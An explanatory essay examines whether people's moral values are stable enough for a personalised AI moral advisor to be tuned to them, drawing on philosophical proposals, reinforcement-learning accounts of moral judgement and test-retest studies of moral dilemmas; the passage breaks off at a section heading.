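# Whether people's moral values are stable enough for an AI moral advisor to be tuned to them

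## What a personalised moral advisor is and what it assumes about its user

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that advises a person on what is morally best to do. Philosophers have proposed several designs since the mid-2010s, mostly as a form of moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral thinking or conduct. The personalised designs start from the user's own moral values, so people who disagree about ethics can all use them. But these designs assume that the values a person gives the system on one day are still a good guide to what that person should do on another.

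Suppose a woman cares about how farm animals live but has no time to find out where every restaurant in town buys its meat. When she books a table, she will probably go by the menu or by how the place looks. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) builds its proposal on cases like hers. The proposed software would look for restaurants that serve only vegetarian food, or only meat from non-intensive farms, and direct her to one. It would also help a user who wants to recycle an empty cup but does not know what it is made of, or whether the contents of that particular bin ever reach a recycling plant.

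Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people fall short of their own moral standards partly because they lack information and partly because they make errors of judgement. For example, racist intuitions can still influence how a committed egalitarian judges people. Weakness of will and bodily states such as low blood sugar make the problem worse, and they suggest sensors that would warn users about these. But the advisor is mainly meant to supply missing facts and correct errors of judgement.

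### How the advisor works

The user supplies the moral criteria, meaning values, goals and principles. Giubilini and Savulescu describe more than one way to do this. A user with clear commitments can state them. Most people have no worked-out moral theory, so the software could instead question the user about what would be appropriate in various circumstances, store the answers, and derive rules from them for later use. The user could also pick a ready-made version. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but does not know which principle applies where could choose an advisor whose criteria come from experts in Catholic doctrine. In the restaurant case, the woman picks animal welfare from the range of ethical criteria the software offers, and the system stores her answer and applies it the next time she eats out.

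Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a panel of moral experts who would set some basic "moral filters", so that the advisor never recommends killing or stealing, whatever the user enters. They accept that killing or stealing is sometimes right, for instance to save a starving person, but reply that such cases are rare and that users who know about the limit can decide for themselves. Within these limits, a liberal, a conservative and a utilitarian could each have an advisor to suit them.

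The software then works much like a restaurant-finder. It collects facts about the surroundings, using the user's criteria to decide which are relevant. It arranges those facts into a model, such as a map of suitable restaurants, then runs the search or calculation and displays the result. For a strict utilitarian, it would calculate only the expected utility of each act, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For other users, expected utility would be one consideration with a certain weight, perhaps alongside religious duties. The result could be a single instruction or a list of options ranked by how well each meets the user's standards. Either way, the advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do".

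The philosophical model for the advisor is Roderick Firth's ideal observer. Firth proposed in 1952 that the meaning of a moral statement lies in how such an observer would react to it, for example with approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can hold all of them in mind at once. It has no particular interests or emotions, it is consistent, and it is otherwise normal. The advisor is also consistent and has no emotions, although it might recommend that the user show compassion or even anger. It has no particular interests either, unless the user instructs it to favour someone. Unlike the observer, it needs only the facts that matter under the user's criteria. It also lacks what Firth called absolutism, because its recommendations vary with who is asking, whereas the observer's reactions do not.

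That last departure lets Giubilini and Savulescu avoid an old difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* describes. An observer with no interests or feelings seems indifferent, and it is hard to see why anybody should trust its verdicts. If the theorist adds compassion and practical wisdom, the definition comes close to "an agent who always judges correctly", which doesn't help anyone who does not already know what correct judgement is. The advisor avoids this because its moral content comes from the user. But that means it has to rely on an ordinary person's values, where Firth relied on the observer's ideal qualities.

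Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, had sketched an earlier version. It would monitor physical and environmental factors that affect moral decisions, alert users to their biases, and advise on the right course of action based on the user's values. It differs most from the 2017 proposal in its set-up. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, say the system provides a broad list of values, the user chooses and ranks some of them, and the recommendation follows the ranking. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, say the user ranks or weights the listed values. Ranking makes the user decide at the start which value takes priority in a conflict. A user of the 2017 advisor who asks for both animal welfare and fair pay may never have considered what to do if the only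 vegetarian restaurant in town underpays its cooks.

People already take personal questions to general-purpose chatbots, though the counts depend heavily on how such questions are defined. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, and found that roughly 6% asked what the user should do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those, and ethics was one of five smaller categories. That probably understates the moral content, because each conversation was filed under its most prominent topic, and a question about a job can also be a moral question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives a much lower figure for a different collection of chatbot logs, in which 92 of 10,000 opening requests sought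 advice and 23 of those 92 involved a conflict of values. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of Americans under 30 reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which people asked a chatbot whether they were doing the right thing and then adopted its verdicts as their own standards.

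### What tuning requires

Tuning means fitting an advisor to one user, using either the values the user states or the user's past choices and writings. It works only if the values recorded at one time and in one setting are still a good basis for advice in others.

This can fail in three ways. The entry may not capture the user's view, her view may change before she makes the decision, or it may depend on the setting in which she gave it. For example, a view she entered at home may not carry over to a dinner where her employer chose the restaurant and is paying.

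How much stability is enough depends on the decision, and a little arithmetic shows why. One simple way to turn weights into advice is to score each option on each value, multiply each score by the user's weight for that value, and add:

score of an option = (weight of honesty × honesty score) + (weight of kindness × kindness score)

Suppose a friend asks the user for an opinion on a bad manuscript. A frank answer scores 9 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and a tactful one scores 6 and 8. If the user gives honesty a weight of 0.60 and kindness 0.40, the frank answer gets 7.0 and the tactful one 6.8, so the advice is to be frank. If the weights shift to 0.55 and 0.45, the totals become 6.75 and 6.9, and the advice is to be tactful, although the user still ranks honesty above kindness. If the alternative to frankness were instead a flattering lie that scores 1 for honesty and 8 for kindness,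 the weight on honesty could fall almost to 0.33 before the advice changed. Unstable weights therefore do most harm in close cases, where people are also likely to want advice, and little harm where one option is far better by the user's own values.

Giubilini and Savulescu define consistency in an AI advisor as giving the same output for the same criteria, the same relevant facts and the same kind of request. An advisor that fully meets this definition can still give a user opposite advice in March and October if the user entered different criteria each time.

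"Good advice" is also ambiguous. Giubilini and Savulescu judge the advisor by the user's own standards, but if those standards have changed since the user entered them, this criterion does not settle whether the old or the new ones count.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to revise their principles, and they count this among the advisor's benefits. Lara and Deckers may therefore overstate what this kind of design assumes when they call the agent's values a "fixed benchmark", as may Liu and colleagues when they object that it wrongly takes people to have a static framework of moral values. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a user who wants to be altruistic in a utilitarian way, impartially and with the greatest possible effect. The advisor tells him to give away most of his income, which he finds excessive. He can decide that giving a lot really is a duty, or follow a milder version of the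 advice, such as giving a third of his income when the software recommends half. Or he can conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a view that requires helping others only when the sacrifice is not too great. The system would store the revised criteria and use them from then on.

Philosophers call the goal of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and considered judgements fit together. Giubilini and Savulescu think the advisor could help with both a narrow form, in which the user makes their views cohere within one moral outlook, and a wide form, in which the user weighs different outlooks against each other.

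The advisor needs its user's values to stay stable between revisions, though not for a lifetime, and it needs the user to notice when a revision is due. Both Lara and Deckers and Liu and colleagues accept that users could change their entries. But Lara and Deckers doubt that many would bother, and Liu and colleagues point out that a person may act on outdated advice before noticing that their values have shifted. The example of the altruist is also weak because his revision starts from an intuition that giving so much is excessive. If he would have felt differently a week later, for no particular reason, then the system has stored a passing feeling as a principle.

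### Values, judgements and preferences

People in this debate use "values" to mean several things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about another. A moral value is a general moral concern, such as honesty or fairness, that guides many judgements. A moral judgement is a verdict that a particular act is right, wrong, permitted or required. A moral preference is a choice between options on moral grounds, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Someone who chooses the younger patient may also judge that either choice is permissible. If she chooses the older one next time, her preference has changed but her judgement may not have.

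A person's judgement can change while the value behind it stays the same. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a parent who must choose between a promotion and more time with her children, and who cares most about the people close to her. That value can support declining the promotion, because being present is how she looks after her children, or equally support accepting it, because the money will help her provide for them in the long run. Suppose she judges one year that she ought to decline, and two years later, when the children are older and the rent is higher, that she ought to accept. An advisor's record of her verdicts would then contain a contradiction that a record of her values would not.

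Her answer can also stay the same while her reason for it changes. She might decline the first time for the children's sake, and the second time because saying no leaves her free for a bigger offer later.

Park and colleagues built something close to a tuned advisor, so their study is a useful check on how far values determine decisions. Each of 121 participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which are broader than moral values and include achievement and security as well as benevolence. Participants then saw eight everyday dilemmas, each with two values in conflict. The researchers treated the option that went with a participant's higher-scoring value as the decision their values favoured. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. One matched the participant on both decision and reasons, one matched only the decision, and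 one matched only the reasons, arguing from the participant's higher-scoring value to the opposite decision. When participants chose which bot they would rather ask for advice, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the one that matched only their decision.

One explanation is that people want an advisor who shares their concerns and challenges their conclusions. Another is that some participants agreed with the supposedly opposite advice. The researchers inferred the "favoured" decision from the questionnaire and did not use it to predict what participants would decide, because one value can motivate different acts. In either case, a value score was a loose guide to the decision a person wanted to hear. The study cannot show whether the scores last, since the median participant finished it in 21 minutes.

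Clear links between values and options were also hard to find. Park and colleagues started with 200 everyday dilemmas and had two language models match each one to a pair of opposing values. Only 18 dilemmas passed all the filters. Some were excluded for other reasons, such as not being open to reasonable disagreement, but an advisor has to handle whatever dilemmas its user has, including those that don't fit neatly into a pair of opposing values.

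### Four kinds of stability

Researchers who study whether moral values are stable may be measuring different things. One is whether a person gives the same answer each time they consider the same case. A reversal is a change from one side of the question to the other. Another is whether a person weighs values the same way across different cases, so that honesty counts as much against kindness when discussing a diagnosis as when discussing a manuscript. This is harder to test because the cases also differ in how much honesty and kindness are at stake.

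The other two kinds belong to groups. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another on a measure over time. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average score. These made-up fairness scores for three people, on a scale from 1 to 6, show how far the two can come apart:

| | First survey | A year later, case A | A year later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
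| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In case A, everyone cares less about fairness than before, but they rank in the same order. The test-retest correlation measures how closely people's scores on one occasion match their scores on the same questions later. Here it is 1, a perfect match, because a correlation ignores a shift that everybody shares. In case B, the average is unchanged, but Ana and Cleo have swapped places.

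An advisor serves one person, so the two group measures matter to it only indirectly. Ana could remain the most fairness-minded of the three for decades while loyalty overtook fairness in her own priorities, and her own priorities determine what the advisor should tell her when the two conflict. Same-case and cross-case stability matter more, and how much each matters depends on the advisor's design. An advisor that follows a ranked or weighted list of values needs the weights to hold across cases. One that derives rules from a user's answers to sample cases also needs the user to answer the same case consistently, since unstable answers would produce unstable rules.

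### Three reasons an answer can change

Even a plain reversal can mean more than one thing. The parent with the job offer might tell her advisor in March that she ought to decline it and in October that she ought to accept.

She may have answered carelessly in March, or been tired, or been nearly undecided and picked a side by chance. Researchers call this kind of noise measurement error, the gap between the answer a person gives and the view the question was meant to record. Her view may not have changed at all, in which case the advisor should not treat her October answer as a change of view.

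Or she may have changed her mind after talking to her grown-up niece, whose mother was rarely home, or after finding a flaw in her own argument. A change of judgement because of new information, argument or reflection is a reasoned change, the kind Giubilini and Savulescu hope their advisor will prompt. A system that kept using her March answer would hold her to a view she has rejected.

Alternatively, her situation may have changed. If her children have started school and the firm has raised the salary, the same concern for her family now favours the opposite choice. The advisor must learn the new facts, but its record of her values can stay the same.

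A framing effect, which fits none of these descriptions neatly, is a change in judgement caused by how a case is worded rather than by its facts. For instance, people might answer differently if one version of the question mentioned "missing their childhood" and the other "securing their future". As with noise, nothing of substance has changed, but framing pushes many people in the same direction, and asking again in the same words will not average it out.

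Noise, framing and reasoned change can each produce a log in which a person declines something and later accepts it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to control what happens between the two answers. Repeating the identical question after a short gap, with nothing new to learn in between, gives an estimate of noise. Changing only the wording isolates the effect of framing. Reasoned change is the hardest to establish, because it requires some record of what the person learned or thought about, and people's own accounts of why they changed their minds are not always reliable.

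## The argument that people have no fixed set of moral values

Liu and colleagues, a group of psychologists and philosophers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 2022 that a personalised moral advisor depends on something its users rarely have, a single set of moral values that holds across time and situations. Their argument has five steps:

1. Each person holds several moral values, and these often compete.
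2. Two learning systems in the brain control judgement and behaviour together. One stores the value of acts, and the other forecasts what acts will lead to.
3. Each system's share of control changes with incentives, experience, time, goals and the complexity of the task, so the same person can respond differently to the same choice.
4. People therefore construct their moral values when they have to choose, to suit the situation and the options in front of them.
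5. So there is no moment at which a user could enter her "true" values into an advisor.

Supporters of moral advisors already accept that values compete. Liu and colleagues consider Savulescu and Maslen's ranked list more realistic than the 2017 design but object that a ranking still assumes one system of values that applies everywhere. The main disagreement begins with the claim about the brain.

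### Two ways of valuing an act

That claim comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and machines learn from reward and punishment. Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, applied it to moral judgement. In Cushman's example, one person won't lie to a man called George because lying is wrong, and another won't because the lie would eventually harm him. Both reasons favour the truth here, but they can conflict. Suppose George asks a friend whether his wedding speech went well, and it was dreadful. She hates lying, but she can see that a lie would let him enjoy the evening and that the truth would help nobody.

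Researchers call the system that stores the value of acts "model-free". For each kind of situation, it stores a value for each act but not the reason for that value. It learns by correcting its predictions. In Cushman's illustration, when an act with an expected value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, the system raises the stored value part of the way, to 1.5. If the friend's lies have mostly ended in scoldings and hurt looks, lying will have a low stored value. That value still counts against lying at the wedding, even though a lie there would do no harm.

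Experiments with rats show the same thing. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let it eat until it loses interest in food and put it back in the apparatus. Under some conditions it keeps pressing the lever, because pressing still has value for it even though the food no longer does.

The forecasting system, which researchers call "model-based", uses a map of which acts lead to which results and chooses the act with the best expected outcome. A rat that relied on this system would stop pressing once it was full, and under other conditions rats do stop. The system can adjust at once to new information, but it needs far more computation because the number of possible sequences of acts and results grows quickly as it looks further ahead.

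People also seem to attach value to harmful acts directly. Cushman describes an experiment in which participants shot a person with a fake gun or hit a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else do these things or made similar movements that didn't mimic harm. Nobody expected an injury, so the aversion probably came from the act itself.

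Crockett adds a third system, which makes people recoil by reflex from anything that predicts a bad outcome. She compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an act. Computational models of choice add up the values the systems give each act and turn the totals into probabilities, so a person will usually, but not always, choose the act with the higher total.

### Whether a change of control is a change of values

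The wedding can serve as a worked example, leaving reflexes aside. Suppose the friend's stored value for lying, compared with telling the truth, is −4, while her forecast of the results favours the lie by 3. Then:

value of lying = (forecasting share × 3) + (stored-value share × −4)

If the forecasting system has 60% of the control, lying scores 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, so she leans slightly towards the lie. If it has 50%, lying scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and she leans towards the truth. Crockett cites evidence that stress moves control from forecasting to stored values, so a bad week at work could shift her from the lie to the truth, even though her dislike of lying and her estimate of its results stay the same.

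Even with constant shares, she would not always do the same thing. In the simplest way of converting scores into probabilities, a score of 0.2 gives her about a 55% chance of lying. Over two such evenings, there is then about a 50% chance that she would lie on one and not the other, although nothing in her had changed. These models therefore predict that a person with fixed valuations will sometimes act differently in close cases, so varying behaviour alone cannot show that the valuations vary.

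Liu and colleagues could reply that an advisor has to record how much honesty counts relative to kindness, and that the shares of control determine this, so the record would have to change if the shares did. This is a good reply if the stored value of an act is part of what the person morally values, but the stored value may not be part of that.

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that people feel a strong aversion to many acts that they don't think are wrong. If an armed robber threatened the customers at the coffee shop Sam visits every morning, Sam might never want to enter a café again, but he wouldn't think it immoral for other people to drink coffee. The participants who hit the doll against the table presumably didn't think they had done something wrong either. Ayars suggests that moral judgement also requires a person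 to recognise that an act breaks a moral rule. If so, a stressed friend who can't bring herself to lie to George may be feeling more aversion without having changed her view of honesty. Her advisor could then use that view as its standard and point out that her reluctance didn't reflect it.

The evidence on what shifts control between forecasting and stored values is also less settled than the argument suggests, and most of what Liu and colleagues cite for it concerns decision-making in general. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) found that participants relied more on forecasting as a task became more complex, but fell back on stored values when it was both complex and uncertain. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) describes a model in which such factors feed into one calculation, and forecasting takes over when its gain in accuracy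 is worth the time and effort. But Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, showed that the standard laboratory task for telling the systems apart does not involve a trade-off between accuracy and effort. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) says it is unknown whether anything in the brain regulates how much control each system has.

Some direct evidence comes from research on moral learning. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people rely more on stored values when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves. This reliance also varies with individual differences in moral judgement, so it may be partly predictable from the person and from who could get hurt.

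If control shifts in predictable ways, a designer could ask for the user's values when she is rested and has plenty of time. Liu and colleagues would answer that no moment is free of bias. The designer needs only a better moment, but the harder problem is deciding which moments are better. Stress seems to push people towards rule-like judgements, so an advisor that trusted only calm answers would tend to favour judgements based on outcomes. A user who believes that lying is wrong whatever the results has no reason to accept that the outcome-based judgements she makes when calm reflect her values better. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the choice of moment is not neutral.

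Learning can also change whether a person relies on moral rules or on cost–benefit reasoning. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other, and learned the outcome after each choice. The cost–benefit option always turned out well for one group, and following the rule always turned out well for the other. In the first experiment, the proportion choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% in the first group and fell from 56% to 44% in the second.

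Participants' ratings of how right the acts were changed less than their choices did, and in the second experiment the ratings showed no significant trend in either group. This fits the idea that behaviour can shift further than judgement. But the two groups also ended up with different general attitudes to sacrificing some people for others, so more than their behaviour changed. In the last experiment, participants who had learned about a way of deciding, not just about particular acts, still showed the change in a seemingly unrelated study an average of about two hours later.

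These results support Liu and colleagues' claim that experience can quickly change how people balance rules against outcomes. They fit less well with the idea that the change is mere fluctuation, since participants moved towards whichever way of deciding had worked. The results do not settle whether an advisor should follow such changes, because the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance. The change also may not have lasted, since the longest gap before the second study was only about nine hours.

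### Values constructed at the moment of choice

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that people construct their moral values or preferences as the need arises. They point to decision by sampling, a theory that people judge how large or good something is by comparing it with a few similar things from memory or from the situation. A £20 donation may seem generous to someone who has just heard about several gifts of £5, and stingy to someone who has heard about gifts of £100. This is a plausible account of how people judge amounts, but it does not show that the comparison created the donor's concern for the poor.

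The lack of a bias-free moment also doesn't prove that people have no true values. Every blood pressure reading is affected by circumstances, such as whether the patient is at home or has just had coffee, but doctors still take several readings and treat their average as informative about the patient. If moral values are like this, any single answer the advisor records will be somewhat wrong, but asking repeatedly will bring its record closer to the user's view.

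The claim that people construct their values is stronger. It means that George's friend has no fixed weighting of honesty against kindness until a choice requires one. An average of her answers would then mostly reflect the mix of situations in which someone asked her. Two learning systems could exist whether or not people construct their values, so their existence isn't evidence either way.

### One rule with different verdicts

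Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that people's judgements depend on context, such as whether a harm is intentional or involves physical contact. But a single stable rule can produce different judgements in different situations.

Suppose George had shown his friend a draft of the speech a week before the wedding, and she had told him it was dull. At the wedding, she tells him it was lovely. On one reading, she gave honesty more weight than kindness when she saw the draft but less at the wedding, so an advisor that recorded her first answer would have got the second case wrong. On the other reading, she has always followed the rule "be frank when the person can still do something about it", which explains both answers.

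A rule like this is easy to invent after the fact, so it needs testing on a new case. If George is due to repeat the speech at a second party next month, the rule predicts that she will now tell him the truth. If her weights simply drift, we have no reason to expect that. An advisor that had recorded only "honesty before kindness" would misread her either way, but a better description of her values would solve the problem only if she follows the rule.

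In one much-studied trolley case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people approve of switching it. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path, and most people object. A person who gives both answers might seem to value five lives over one in the first case and abandon that value in the second.

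However, Ayars notes that a traditional principle, the doctrine of double effect, produces both answers. It sometimes permits a harm as an unavoidable side effect of a greater good, even when intending that harm would be wrong. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would survive even if the track were empty. On the bridge, the five survive only because the man's body stops the trolley.

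This explanation has trouble with a case Crockett describes, in which the bystander flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the man on the bridge. His body again stops the trolley, so double effect implies the same verdict as for pushing him, yet people are more willing to approve of the trapdoor. A defender of stable rules would have to add a clause about physical contact. Some users might accept that clause as part of their ethics. Others would probably be embarrassed by it, and for them physical contact seems more like an influence on their judgment that they would want an advisor to correct.

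Some moral verdicts are less sensitive to context than others. Ayars reports that about 90% of people condemn the push, with little difference between cultures or educational levels, and that the verdict resists many context effects that alter answers to the side-track case. An advisor might therefore have stable verdicts to rely on in some cases and very few in others.

### Moral particularism

Moral particularism is the view that a feature of an act can count in its favour in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. For example, the truth of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark reveals a neighbour's illness, its truth is part of what makes it a betrayal. Particularists therefore doubt that a fixed list of principles can capture what matters in every case.

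Particularism challenges tuning more deeply than a shift in weights does. An advisor that adds up weighted scores treats honesty as always counting in an option's favour, even when something else outweighs it. On a particularist view, honesty may have no weight in some cases and negative weight in others, and no one can list those cases in advance. Liu and colleagues think this view fits moral psychology better because people prioritise different features as situations change, and need that flexibility to respond to new situations.

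Particularism only partly fits this argument. It is a theory about what makes acts right or wrong, and people could judge in a particularist way even if the theory were false. It makes sense of verdicts that vary between situations, but it does not justify giving different answers to exactly the same case. A particularist who thinks honesty matters on Monday and not on Tuesday must think that the cases differ in some way.

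In the talk *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors*, partly based on the 2022 paper, Liu (2023) recast consistency as a question of which features make two cases alike, since any two acts differ in some way. This makes it harder for an advisor to accuse its user of inconsistency, and equally hard for a critic to infer from her differing verdicts that she has no stable values, because both need to know which differences matter to her.

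### Replies and answers

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that people's inconsistency is a reason to build the advisor, since its purpose is to correct inconsistency. They answer that a mental picture of an event is always simpler than the event itself, so a person can picture the same event in several ways, each emphasising different features. They argue that no objective standard makes one of these pictures superior, and that an external device will not change how the brain represents things.

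The point about the device is weak. A calculator does not change how people add in their heads, but it still corrects their totals. The point about standards is more serious, because arithmetic has objectively right answers. Even so, a personalised advisor does not need an objective standard if the user has her own standard. Liu and colleagues mention evidence that people give less weight to causes and intentions when they blame members of another group. Many users would call this unfair as soon as someone pointed it out. Their own values would then determine which way of seeing the case the advisor should prefer.

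Users can also be wrong about how their own judgements work. When people blame someone, they attend to what the person caused, whether it was intentional and how much harm it did. When they praise someone, they attend more to the motive. Liu and colleagues argue that blame and praise serve different social purposes, although most people assume they mirror each other. A user might tell her advisor to treat the two alike and then find its advice jarring. A stated wish for consistency can therefore rest on a mistake, but it doesn't always, since she might learn how the two differ and still want to praise people more evenly.

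Another reply is that users can update their entries. Liu and colleagues answer that people may notice a shift in their values too late. The shift can be gradual, as when growing hate speech leads people to rethink the limits of free speech. It can also be sudden, as in their example of someone watching a video of George Floyd's murder. Updating one value may affect others too. Someone who comes to care more about racial equality may need to reconsider her views on justice and police accountability, and it is unclear how the system should work out those effects.

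How much the delay matters depends on how fast values change, and Liu and colleagues give no figure. A user who reviews her entries every year would receive little outdated advice if her views shifted once in ten years, but a lot if they shifted weekly. The objection is also in tension with the claim that people construct their values when they choose. A user can be late to notice a shift only if she held one view for a while and then another. If she constructs her values afresh each time, she has no lasting change to notice, and more frequent updates would not help. The argument thus contains two worries, slow drift and construction on the spot, and a reminder to review one's entries could reduce only the first.

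A third possibility is that people's values stay the same while the weight they give them changes. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. They say that some moral values may be fairly stable over the medium term, although context and events can alter their weight or how a person expresses them, and experience can change other values outright. They describe an environmentalist whose family lives a flight away. She can care about her carbon footprint and her family for decades and still not know which should take priority this Christmas.

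Stable values would be enough for an advisor to help the diner, even if their weights shifted, because she only wants a restaurant that suits her concern for farm animals. But the environmentalist already knows what she cares about and wants help with a conflict between her values. That advice depends on how much weight she gives each value, so stable values alone would not be enough.

### The 2024 concession and the self

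Giubilini and Savulescu designed the advisor that Liu and colleagues criticised. In a later paper with other colleagues, they write that earlier proposals, including their own, share the weakness that they "assume personal morality is static". They also accept that it may not always make sense to speak of "true" moral values that exist before a person's decisions.

Giubilini and colleagues argue that letting users revise their criteria, as the 2017 design did, isn't enough, because the advisor still works from fixed entries and doesn't model how the user is changing. The concession is therefore mainly about whether the user or the system has to keep track of change. It is also weak independent evidence, because Giubilini and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues for the effect of context and rely on a survey study that Liu and colleagues had also cited for change over time.

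The concession raises the question of what it means to be true to oneself. Giubilini and colleagues contrast two traditions on this question. On the discovery account, which they associate with the philosopher Charles Taylor, a person has a relatively stable inner nature and lives authentically by finding and realising it. On the creation account, which they associate with Harry Frankfurt and David DeGrazia, people make themselves who they are by endorsing some of their desires and values over others. Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism is a strong form of the creation account, in which a person's choices come first and define the self.

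If a user discovers her values, an entry in the advisor such as "honesty before kindness" can be accurate or inaccurate, and the designer's task is to make it accurate. If she creates them, entering the value is itself a small commitment, and each later decision to follow or reject the advice helps to settle what she values. Liu and colleagues suggest that an existentialist might call the advisor inauthentic, because it requires people to set out principles before they act on them.

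They also use Sartre's story of a young man who cannot decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea of what that priest will say, so by choosing his advisor he has partly chosen the answer. So has someone who picks the criteria for her own AI advisor. But Sartre's point applies to every source of advice, including friends, so it isn't a reason to avoid software in particular.

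Giubilini and colleagues combine the two accounts. They think a fairly stable self guides a person's choices over the short and medium term, while changing circumstances and the choices themselves reshape it over longer periods. This concedes much less than Liu and colleagues claim. An advisor could be tuned to a self that is stable for months or a few years if it were updated often enough, but it could not be tuned to values constructed at each choice.

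If people partly form their values by choosing, as the combined view holds, introspection will miss some of those values, and past behaviour becomes useful evidence for an advisor. A woman who calls herself an environmentalist but flies every month may learn something about her values from the record of her flights. The record does not show whether she should revise her view of herself or her travel plans, and Giubilini and colleagues would leave that decision to her.

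### How capable the advisor would have to be

Liu and colleagues doubted that any ordinary software could handle this much variation, because an advisor would have to learn and predict how each user prioritises moral considerations in every situation where she might consult it. They wrote that such a system "may as well be regarded as a form of artificial general intelligence", meaning an AI with broad, human-like ability across tasks, and put it outside the scope of their paper. They suggested instead an advisor for a single field such as medicine.

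That judgement dates from 2022, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Two years later, Giubilini and colleagues proposed using a language model trained on a user's own writings to follow her changing values, although they were uncertain whether this was feasible. How well such models predict individuals has to be tested by experiment. The 2022 standard, predicting someone's priorities in every possible situation, was also very demanding. A close friend can't meet it but may still give her good advice in the situations that come up.

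More capable AI would help only with some kinds of variation. If a user's priorities change with her circumstances in a regular way, a system could in principle learn the pattern, and an advisor could be tuned to that stable pattern. If they change at random, no system could learn to predict them, however intelligent.

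## Asking the same person the same moral question again

Few researchers have measured the noise in moral judgements by giving the same people the same case twice within a short time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, knew of only one earlier study that had addressed the question directly. They treat repetition as a minimum test of whether values guide judgement. If a concern such as honesty guides a woman's judgements across different situations, she should at least judge an identical situation the same way a week later. People also seem to expect more consistency in moral judgements than in tastes. Someone who called capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday would be expected to explain the change, whereas a diner who ordered pasta one day and pizza the next would not.

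### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which somebody can save several people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". The researchers recruited 461 people online, nearly all of them British, and after dropouts and attention checks they had 288 who had answered twice, 6–8 days apart. The second round used the same cases in the same order, but the characters had new names so that participants would be less likely to remember the cases.

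The researchers counted a change in rating as a reversal only when it crossed the midpoint, so a change from 7 to 5 did not count.

| Dilemma | The act in question | Test-retest correlation | Rating changed | Rating reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | Make noises that draw a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
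| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient for the organs that five others need | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| All six | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of all ratings changed. In roughly half of those cases, the participant stayed on the same side and only felt more or less strongly about it. Another 11% of all ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, and 14% switched sides. The switches are the changes that would reverse an advisor's recommendation, and many were more than slight shifts across the midpoint, since the average switch covered 3.6 points of the scale.

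The correlation between people's first and second answers is a poor guide to how often they change their minds. Transplant had the fewest reversals but nearly the lowest correlation. A correlation depends on differences between people, and presumably almost everyone condemned the surgeon, so their answers differed little. The reversal rate is more useful for an advisor with one user.

The few people who reversed on Transplant moved 4.6 points on average. A jump that large, on a case most people find easy, may well come from misreading the question or clicking carelessly. Gas had more than twice as many reversals, and they were smaller on average, so genuine wavering probably explains more of them.

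The reversals were spread across many participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never reversed, 33% did so once, 16% twice and about 5% more often. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, at the rates in the table, about 41% would never have reversed, which is only a little below the actual figure. So a designer could not solve the problem by finding a few unreliable users and asking them to answer again.

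### How much error would explain the reversals

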